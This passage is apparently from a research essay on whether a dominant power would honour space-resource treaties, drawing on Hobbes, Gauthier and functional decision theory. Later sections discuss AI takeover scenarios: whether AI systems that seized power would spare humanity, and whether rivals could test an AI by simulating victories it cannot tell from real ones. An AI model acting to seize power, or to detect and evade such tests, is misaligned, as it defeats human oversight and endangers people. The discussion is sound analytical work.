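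| Other civilisations | A stronger power elsewhere might object | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative, and the lead would be complete only on Earth |

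## Is it rational to keep a promise nobody can enforce?

If rationality alone required an actor to keep its promises, a dominant actor might keep an agreement even if it neither feared nor cared about the other parties. Realists would then be wrong that only its values could restrain it. Philosophers have tried since the seventeenth century to show that rationality does require this.

### Hobbes and the Foole

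Hobbes discusses this problem in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* ("Of Other Laws of Nature" in the Standard Ebooks edition) through a character he calls the Foole. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice. He asks only whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since everyone has to look after his own good. He particularly has in mind a breach that gains a man so much that he can "neglect not only the dispraise, and revilings, but also the power of other men", which is almost exactly the dominant actor's position. One of his examples is taking a kingdom by unjust violence when no harm can come of it.

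Hobbes puts little trust in covenants that nobody can enforce, but he argues that a person whose partner has already performed has good reason to perform too. Nobody can survive a state of war by his own strength, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat the people who help him can join a society only if its members misjudge him, and he can't rely on their mistakes to keep him safe. Cheating is therefore unwise even when it happens to succeed. Hobbes adds that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win a kingdom, and that by winning one he would teach others to take it from him in the same way.

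Hobbes's answer is a good one to give someone who still needs help. It assumes that people are roughly equal in power, which would be false of an actor with a decisive strategic advantage. His warning to rebels also assumes that they don't yet know whether they will succeed. Once an actor has won, the odds it faced no longer matter, and it can safely set a bad example if nobody can follow it. So Hobbes gives an actor a reason to keep its agreements while it is gaining dominance, but not afterwards.

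His reply has another weakness. The covenant-breaker he describes openly declares that cheating is reasonable, and a cleverer one would keep quiet about it.

### Gauthier's answer

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the Foole a better answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier's argument has two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with people who share it, because they will then cooperate with you. Second, once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

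Gauthier contrasts two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what will benefit her most, even if that means breaking a promise. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial bargain even when cheating would benefit her more, provided she expects enough cooperation from others to end up better off than if nobody cooperated. She still cheats when dealing with a known cheat.

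Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out the simplest version of the first step, in which everyone can tell which kind of maximiser everyone else is. In the notation of the lunar mining example, a straightforward maximiser gets P because nobody will cooperate with her. If r is the chance that a partner is a constrained maximiser, a constrained maximiser can expect rR + (1 − r)P, which is more than P whenever r is above zero.

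Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier assumes only that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing. As Koons (1994) puts the point, people are more likely to take me for a constrained maximiser if I really am one. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a cheat, who recognises her and exploits her. Gauthier's condition for constrained maximisation to pay is then

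p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − r)/r] × (P − S)/(R − P).

With the evenly matched payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) and a population that is half constrained maximisers, p/q must exceed 2.5 for constrained maximisers to do better than cheats. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and constrained maximisers average 1.7 while cheats average 1.4. If q rises to 0.4, the ratio falls to 2, and cheats do better, by 1.8 to 1.6. Constrained maximisers therefore do better only if people are fairly good at spotting cheats.

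A party with an overwhelming lead does better in open conflict than under the agreement, so even a constrained maximiser in that position would have no reason to enter it. Gauthier's reasoning can help the weaker side only if the parties made the agreement earlier, when both expected to gain from it.

The first step also has a gap. Mintoff points out that if two constrained maximisers will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, both may wait. He discusses a solution proposed by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, in which each looks for something more definite in the other, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second. A treaty would require this readiness of a dominant actor, because the other side would have already kept its part by holding back during the race, leaving only the winner's part to be kept.

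Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case works for one actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules, but not for rational actors who are all choosing their dispositions. Two great powers negotiating over space would both be choosing theirs. Each would benefit from being honest if the other was likely to be honest, but if both expected to be cheated, neither would gain by becoming honest.

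### The traveller in the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the problem of moving second in a story about a hitchhiker. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the story to argue for a new theory of rational choice. In its version, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

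Suppose she reaches the city. According to causal decision theory, the standard view among many philosophers, she should choose the act with the best effects from now on. She is already safe and paying would only cost her $1,000, so she should refuse. But if she reasons like this, she probably never gets to the city. In the desert she knows that she won't pay, the driver can tell she is lying, and he leaves her there.

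Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may also have been run elsewhere. The driver made his choice by predicting what the traveller's reasoning would lead her to do. She should therefore ask which result of that reasoning would have the best consequences, including its consequences for the prediction. She pays, because the driver probably rescues her if her reasoning leads her to pay and probably doesn't if it leads her to refuse.

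A traveller who would pay has an expected loss of $10,990, compared with $990,000 for one who would refuse. Nearly all of the first traveller's expected loss comes from the 1% chance that the driver wrongly disbelieves her. Paying would still be the better policy if the driver were right only slightly more than half the time, because the ride is worth a thousand times what it costs.

A traveller who followed causal decision theory would bind herself to pay if she could do so before the driver decided. Yudkowsky and Soares think this counts against the theory, since people who follow it would want to stop following it. Some causal decision theorists accept that they would want to, and say that it can be rational to bind yourself and equally rational, if you are not bound, to keep the $1,000.

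### Having a disposition and acting on it

The same disagreement is behind the main objection to Gauthier's second step, which is that it may be rational to become a certain kind of person and still be irrational to do what that kind of person does. Parfit imagined a man facing an armed robber who threatens to harm his family unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was sensible, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence sensible.

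In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would be paid in the morning, and could then change your mind and keep the money. Most people see no reason to drink once they have been paid. But if you know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you could intend to.

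A functional decision theorist can answer that whether keeping the promise is rational depends on what the other party responds to. If the driver's choice depends on what the traveller will actually do in the city, she can't get the ride and also keep the $1,000. If it depends only on what she intends now, she loses nothing by changing her mind later. Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't protect the driver from a traveller who honestly expected to pay and then decided not to.

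This problem is severe for treaty partners, who can at best find out what a government intends when it signs. That government may be sincere and still have no idea what it would do with a power nobody has ever had.

### Could the other side tell?

A cautious power can do better by being honest even if powers are only modestly better than chance at judging each other's honesty. In Moorhouse's example of two powers that care about orders of magnitude, an even split is worth about 3.7 to each, and a race at even odds is worth 2. A power that signs an agreement intending to cheat can expect 3.85 if its partner is honest, since it takes everything if it wins and still gets half if it loses. If half of all powers are honest, and each has the same chance of judging another correctly, honesty is the better strategy when that chance is above about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. For powers that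 value every unit equally, honesty is never the better strategy, however accurate their judgments, because an even split is worth no more to them than a race at even odds.

However, each side has to judge how the other would behave after winning. Mintoff notes that Gauthier compares only two dispositions when there are many others. One is to keep every bargain until nobody can punish you, and then stop. A power with this disposition would have a perfect record up to the day it became dominant. Its rivals could be excellent at recognising ordinary cheats and still do no better than chance at recognising this kind.

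*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares predicting another agent's decisions with judging it by its reputation. Governments mostly have to judge each other by reputation, but they earn their reputations while others can punish them for breaking promises. Promises kept to much weaker countries are more informative. For example, the American handover of the Panama Canal is better evidence of how the United States might treat a helpless partner than its arms control record with Moscow is, although Panama was not completely helpless.

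Gauthier's translucent people give themselves away partly because pretending is hard. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt help honest people recognise one another because they are difficult to fake. Governments don't show such emotions, and their diplomats may sincerely repeat promises that their leaders do not intend to keep. Personal meetings between leaders are not a much more reliable guide to their intentions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain told his sister that Hitler had given him the impression of a man who would keep his word, but German troops occupied Prague the following March.

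Accurately judging the leader who makes a promise may not help, because a successor may decide whether to keep it. In March 2015, while Barack Obama's government was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel the deal. Iran agreed to the deal that July, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018.

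Suppose each new government has an 80% chance of keeping an agreement it inherits. After three changes of government, the chance that all three have kept it is about 51%. In Moorhouse's example, that could still be enough to make signing worthwhile, because a power that would have to make large sacrifices needed only a 32% chance that the deal would hold. But a new leader can defend breaking the agreement in a way that Parfit's traveller can't, by saying that the other side made its prediction about her predecessor and that her own decision had no influence on it.

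The other side could look at institutions instead of leaders. If it signed because courts and a legislature would enforce the treaty on anyone in office, changes of leader would matter less. But the leader would then be restrained by the losses that people inside the country can impose on her rather than by her own rationality.

An AI system might meet the detection condition more easily than a government. It need not retire, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a predictor that simulates the agent in a computer. A rival with a copy of the system could run it through thousands of simulated victories and see whether it shared the proceeds. The test would be informative only if the system couldn't tell a simulated victory from a real one and nobody altered the system afterwards. An AI system that could rewrite itself might also remove its own ability to cheat before the other side decided whether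 to sign, as the causal decision theorist in the desert would like to do. Its rivals would need to verify that the change was real and that the system couldn't reverse it later.

### Whose consent was worth having?

The traveller owes her life to the driver, but a dominant actor may owe the other parties to a treaty very little. Functional decision theory gives the actor a reason to keep its promise only if it benefited from their trust and would have lost that benefit if they had predicted a betrayal.

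The Outer Space Treaty does badly by this standard. The Soviet Union signed in 1967 to prevent an arms race in orbit and to stop the Americans claiming the Moon. Suppose the United States became dominant in 2040 and seized the asteroids. It is hard to believe that the Soviet Union would have refused to sign if it had foreseen this. Its signature therefore did not depend on what an American government in 2040 would decide. Other countries' restraint today may depend a little more on such forecasts, but nobody can yet profit from mining an asteroid, so they give up almost nothing by holding back, and the future dominant power gains almost nothing from their restraint.

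A new agreement between the leading AI powers could give the eventual winner a much stronger reason to keep its promise than earlier space agreements do. When each side is equally likely to win, a cautious power gains a great deal from its rival's agreement to share instead of racing. But a power that was already nearly certain to win when it agreed to an even split would have gained nothing from the other side's trust, so it would not have this reason to keep its promise.

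Most countries have no chance of winning the AI race. If the United States and China agreed to divide the Solar System and leave a tenth of it to everyone else, the winner might have good reason to honour its rival's share but no reason to honour the tenth left to the others. Gauthier accepted a similar result for morality in general, because he based it on mutual advantage, which leaves out those who have nothing to offer. A smaller country could avoid this only if it had something the leaders needed when the agreement was made, as the Netherlands and Taiwan do in chipmaking, and gave it in exchange for a share.

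The winner might also object to how the weaker side obtained its share. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens to publish a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000. She makes the threat only when she predicts that the victim will pay. They argue that the victim should refuse, even after receiving the threat, because blackmailers leave people alone if they expect them to refuse. On their figures, refusing is the better policy as long as there is less than a 0.1% chance that the blackmailer mistakenly threatens someone who would refuse.

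A dominant actor could apply this reasoning to a treaty signed under threat of sabotage. If its rival threatened a mutually harmful attack only to extract a share of the asteroids, the actor could treat its promise as one made to a blackmailer. If the rival would have attacked anyway to protect itself, the treaty led it to hold back, and the comparison with the driver is closer. The two kinds of threat may be hard to tell apart years later, and the dominant actor would be judging its own case.

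### Reason or one more value?

Realists might reply that a disposition to keep unenforceable promises is just another value, which belongs in V with kindness and a sense of honour. In the lunar mining example, a party with an overwhelming lead would keep the agreement if acting on its values were worth more than 51 to it. A straightforward maximiser who valued honesty that much would behave like a constrained maximiser who placed no value on it.

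If breaking the agreement became worth 100, the honest maximiser would break it, because the prize would now exceed the value she places on honesty. The constrained maximiser would still keep it, because she considers whether the bargain was good when she made it. A value can also cover people who had nothing to bargain with. Someone who cares about Kenyans would leave them a share of the asteroids even if Kenya could never have affected the race.

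The disposition also doesn't require any particular goals. An actor that wanted only more energy could follow functional decision theory, and would keep a bargain if being predictably faithful had given it the best prospect of getting energy. This is a good reason to count the disposition as a way of reasoning rather than a value. If the argument worked, it would be very useful, because the disposition could restrain even an actor that cared about nobody.

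But intelligence alone may not lead an actor to reason this way. Very capable people defend both causal and functional decision theory, and they understand the other side's arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to work out what would follow if a fixed procedure had given a different answer, which is central to functional decision theory. That gap makes it easier for a winner to decide that nobody had really predicted its choice, and it would have much to gain from that conclusion.

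The weaker side would have to judge the winner's way of reasoning before signing, much as it would judge the winner's values, and could do nothing about either afterwards. The realist conclusion therefore needs a small correction. Only a dominant actor's values or its way of making decisions would restrain it, and its way of making decisions would protect only those whose trust had been valuable to it.

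## How much would depend on the dominant actor's values?

If nobody at home or abroad can punish a dominant actor, it keeps an agreement only while its own values outweigh what it would gain by defecting. That gain depends on what the actor wants resources for. A weak sense of honour might be enough to protect an agreement if the actor would gain little by breaking it, but even a strong one might not be enough if the actor wants unlimited resources.

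### The price of keeping a bargain

Suppose the winner has promised to hand over half of its 10,000 units of resources, and its satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of what it has. Having all the units rather than one raises its satisfaction by ln 10,000, or about 9.2. Keeping the promise lowers it by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the winner instead valued every unit equally, keeping the promise would halve its satisfaction.

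| Share given up | Cost to the logarithmic actor | As a share of its 9.2 | Cost to the linear actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 7.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 25% | 90% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 50% | 99% |

Giving up half the stock lowers the logarithmic actor's utility by 0.69, whether the stock is one asteroid or a thousand galaxies. If it values keeping its word at 0.7, it will share equally at any scale. The linear actor loses more by sharing as the stock grows, so it would share equally at any scale only if the value it placed on keeping its word grew too. If it values keeping its word at 100 units, it will keep a promise that requires giving up 50 units but break one that requires giving up 5,000.

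Read strictly, the non-appropriation principle requires more than sharing. The Sun's total output is about 2.2 billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth. If the logarithmic actor limited itself to that sunlight when it could have had the whole output, it would lose 21.5 units of utility, 31 times what it would lose by giving up half. Diminishing returns therefore make a promise to share the Solar System much easier to keep than a promise to leave it alone.

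### Wants that grow with wealth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom contrasts an aim that more resources would always serve better with one that needs relatively few. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might want to turn all reachable matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, so every additional galaxy would help. Most people could comfortably fulfil their hopes for their families and their civilisation within the Milky Way. Bostrom suggests reserving that galaxy for them, which would leave about a hundred billion others for pleasure. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar division in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

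An aim that looks modest can also have no limit. Bostrom imagines an AI system whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps making more to reduce the chance that it has failed.

People have several aims at once, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that those with the slowest diminishing returns come to dominate as people get richer. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of what he spends on comfort, and by 0.001 for every unit he spends on shrines to himself. He spends his first 1,000 units on comfort, because each of them adds more than 0.001, and the rest on shrines. If he has 10,000 units, he spends 9,000 on shrines. Giving up half of his resources would then lower his satisfaction by 5, compared with 0.69 if he cared only about comfort.

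The same ruler with only 10 units would build no shrines, and his rivals might reasonably conclude that he had modest tastes. This seriously weakens the hope that a cautious power would keep an even split because it gains so little from the second half. The power's caution today is evidence of how it values the amounts it has now, which are tiny compared with the Sun's output.

The slowly diminishing aim might be kindness instead. Then the ruler would spend 9,000 units on other people, though he might not spend them as a treaty requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse think extreme wealth will raise the share of resources that goes to altruism, but they doubt that altruism will receive most of the total. They estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

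### Would a superintelligence spare a little sunlight?

Leaving Earth the sunlight it already gets would be the easiest promise for a dominant actor to keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that AI systems that did not care about people would break even this one. Leaving a gap in a complete Dyson swarm would give up about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault can afford to give that away, but his wealth doesn't make him want to send $77 to everyone who would like it.

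Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people could pay for the sunlight. The theory of comparative advantage shows that a country that is better at making everything can still gain by trading with a less productive one, but not that it gains more by trading than by taking the other country's land.

His argument is correct if V is zero, because the actor would then break any promise with a positive G. The dispute is about whether V would be zero. Commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare something for others would have been right. One added that Earth would be asking to keep something it already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. Several wanted Yudkowsky to answer Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who thinks that advanced AI might well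 care slightly about the people it had displaced, as people care slightly about weaker creatures.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay an AI civilisation's industrial growth by less than a month, and that preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the resources that civilisation could eventually reach. His rough guess is that there is an 85% chance that AI systems which had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. They might be too impatient to accept the delay, be racing one another, or never act on such a minor goal. The possibility of a race suggests that weaker parties might be safer with one secure winner than with several rivals who could not risk a month's delay.

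Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a little concern has to be the right kind of concern. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* suggests that an AI system that wanted to preserve people might likewise edit them first. Or the system might care about all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous ones.

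Human rulers are a more hopeful case, since few people are completely indifferent to whether everyone else lives. In 2024 the main donor countries spent about 0.33% of their national income on foreign aid. If a dominant actor left others the same share of the Sun's output, they would have about seven million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The actor could still break the non-appropriation principle by taking the rest.

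### Which values protect an agreement

A dominant actor could be generous and still be a bad treaty partner. Britain spent about sixty years in the nineteenth century suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, though no other country could have forced it to. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that this cost 1.8% of its national income a year. But in 1845, when Brazil ended an agreement that let British warships search its vessels, Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships anyway, overriding a weaker state's legal rights out of concern for the people on board.

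Most people today would say Britain was right. But a dominant actor could use the same reasoning to take an asteroid from a government that it expected to misuse it. The actor would keep terms it thought foolish or unjust only if it valued keeping promises, and even then only as it interpreted them.

Krisch's point that a state must accept real limits to gain legitimacy holds only while other people make up their own minds. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects that most of the population under a dictator with advanced AI would be digital beings, whom the dictator could design to approve of the regime. Such a ruler could have legitimacy without accepting any limits.

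Ideology could help or harm an agreement. A movement that believed it had a duty to fill the galaxy with its own civilisation would see every star it left to others as wasted. One that thought nobody should own space might obey Article II more strictly than any government does now.

A dominant actor can also contain groups with each of these values, and a minority that cares about the treaty might offer the majority something in return for keeping it. MacAskill and Moorhouse are optimistic about such trades when the two groups want different things, such as when one wants nearby planets and the other only wants as much energy as possible. They expect much less from trade between groups that both value every unit of resources equally. If 5% of a coalition wanted to leave resources to outsiders and everyone else wanted as much as possible, the 5% could probably give away little more than their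 own share.

### Does winning select for bad values?

People who break promises might be more likely to become dominant. MacAskill thinks the people likely to become global dictators are more narcissistic, Machiavellian, psychopathic and sadistic than average. Suppose one in ten candidates for power is ruthless, and ruthlessness makes a candidate three times as likely to win each promotion. The ruthless would make up 25% of those left after one promotion, 50% after two and 75% after three.

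A treaty with weak inspections could make it more likely that the eventual winner is a power that ignores treaties, because the treaty holds back those who keep it. Suppose that half of all powers are honest, and that an honest power that makes sacrifices for a deal has a 30% chance of winning against a cheat. If powers meet in random pairs and are otherwise evenly matched, the winner will be honest 40% of the time. If the sacrifices cut the honest power's chance to 10%, the winner will be honest 30% of the time.

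Ruthlessness also makes it harder to gain power, because staff leave, allies hesitate and investors ask for guarantees. A reputation for fairness can therefore be a considerable advantage. That advantage would shrink if AI systems could do the work of the staff and allies, as they might in the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

The kind of contest also matters. Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill conflates two ways values might stop changing. One power might take over the world and prevent any departure from its wishes, or decentralised competition might gradually make the fittest values the most common. A takeover happens once, so an actor with unusually good values could win by luck. Luck would matter less in continuing competition, which would favour whoever held back least, as it does among Hanson's interstellar colonists.

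However, competition could favor patient people, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that altruists might save more than others because they care about future generations. If one group's wealth grew by 5% a year and another's by 2%, the first group's wealth relative to the second's would double in about 24 years. But equally patient selfish people would do just as well, and an AI transition that took less than a decade would leave little time for such gains to build up.

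### Would values survive victory?

A dominant actor might not keep the values it had when it signed a space agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of today's moral agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth, and that people also conform because unpopular views make trade and cooperation harder. A dominant actor would have plenty of those things and little need to conform. Advice from superintelligent AI might not bring its values closer to anyone else's. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

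A dominant power could also stop its values from changing, as they often have when rulers died and their successors disagreed with them. MacAskill describes how such a power could have an AI system enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Rulers who lived indefinitely, or who altered their own minds to make a belief unshakeable, could achieve something similar. Even a ruler who was sure of only ten years in power might use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty more.

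If the dominant actor's values persisted, they could protect a treaty as easily as end one. If developers trained AI systems to honour commitments before anyone became dominant, and the winner could not or would not retrain them, promise-keeping might last as long as the systems did. But a dictator who did not value keeping promises when he won would face little pressure to start, because, as MacAskill notes, he would never have to hear an opposing argument.

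### Could a treaty change what the winner wants?

Constructivists explain what states want by their shared ideas and their past dealings with one another, so they reject the realist argument's separation of the dominant actor's values from the agreements it has made. Alexander Wendt argued in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that the absence of a world government does not by itself make states selfish or hostile, and that states learn to see one another as enemies or friends from how they treat one another. In a later reply to Mearsheimer, he pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones do.

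In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how a new rule can become part of what states want. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once about a third of states have done so, many others follow, often because they want to be respectable members of international society. Eventually officials, soldiers and lawyers learn the rule in their training and follow it out of habit. People stop arguing about it, just as people in most countries have stopped arguing about whether women should vote.

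If the non-appropriation principle went through these stages, it could restrain a dominant actor that nobody could punish. The people running that actor would have grown up with the rule and might not think of breaking it, or might be ashamed to. G would still have to be smaller than V, but the treaty would have helped to determine V.

Rules adopted under pressure can become sincere beliefs. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after years of US government pressure, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most Mormons now disapprove of it. MacAskill also thinks the American founders may have influenced the very long-term future by writing liberal values into a constitution. Those values have lasted, in modified form, for about 250 years. A dominant United States might build them into its AI systems.

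Part of the Outer Space Treaty may have become a habit of this kind. In 1969 Congress required American astronauts to plant only the US flag on the Moon when the government paid for the whole mission, but stated that the flag was not a claim of sovereignty. Its 2015 law on space resources also disclaims sovereignty, which suggests that American legislators still take the ban on territorial claims for granted. But the same law gives miners ownership rights, and officials who learn both rules together could sincerely respect the treaty while their country's companies took the asteroids.

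Realists answer that such habits disappear when the stakes rise. On 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt appealed to the countries at war not to bomb civilians in undefended cities. In March 1945, still under Roosevelt, American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Japan could not do the same to American cities. Italy had ratified the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons in war, but used mustard gas in Ethiopia ten years later, against an enemy that could not reply in kind. Germany had even deadlier gases in the Second World War and did not use them on the battlefield against Britain or the United States, which could have retaliated. This pattern fits the balance thesis much better than it fits the idea that states had come to find gas unthinkable.

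A constructivist can object that Roosevelt's bombers were fighting a world war, whereas a dominant actor would be safe enough to act on its principles, as Britain was when it suppressed the slave trade. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain the conduct of Italy, which was in no danger from Ethiopia. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a country has adopted a rule sincerely until breaking it becomes both profitable and safe. No country has yet been in that position with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation.

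Time may be a bigger obstacle. The campaign for women's votes took several generations, while the AI transition that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast could take less than ten years. MacAskill suggests in another Forethought essay that public discussion of large-scale uses of space could set the defaults from which countries later negotiate. That would take less time than changing what countries want. The habit of respecting the treaty would also be lost if AI systems replaced the lawyers and officials who had learned it, unless somebody had trained those systems to respect the treaty too.
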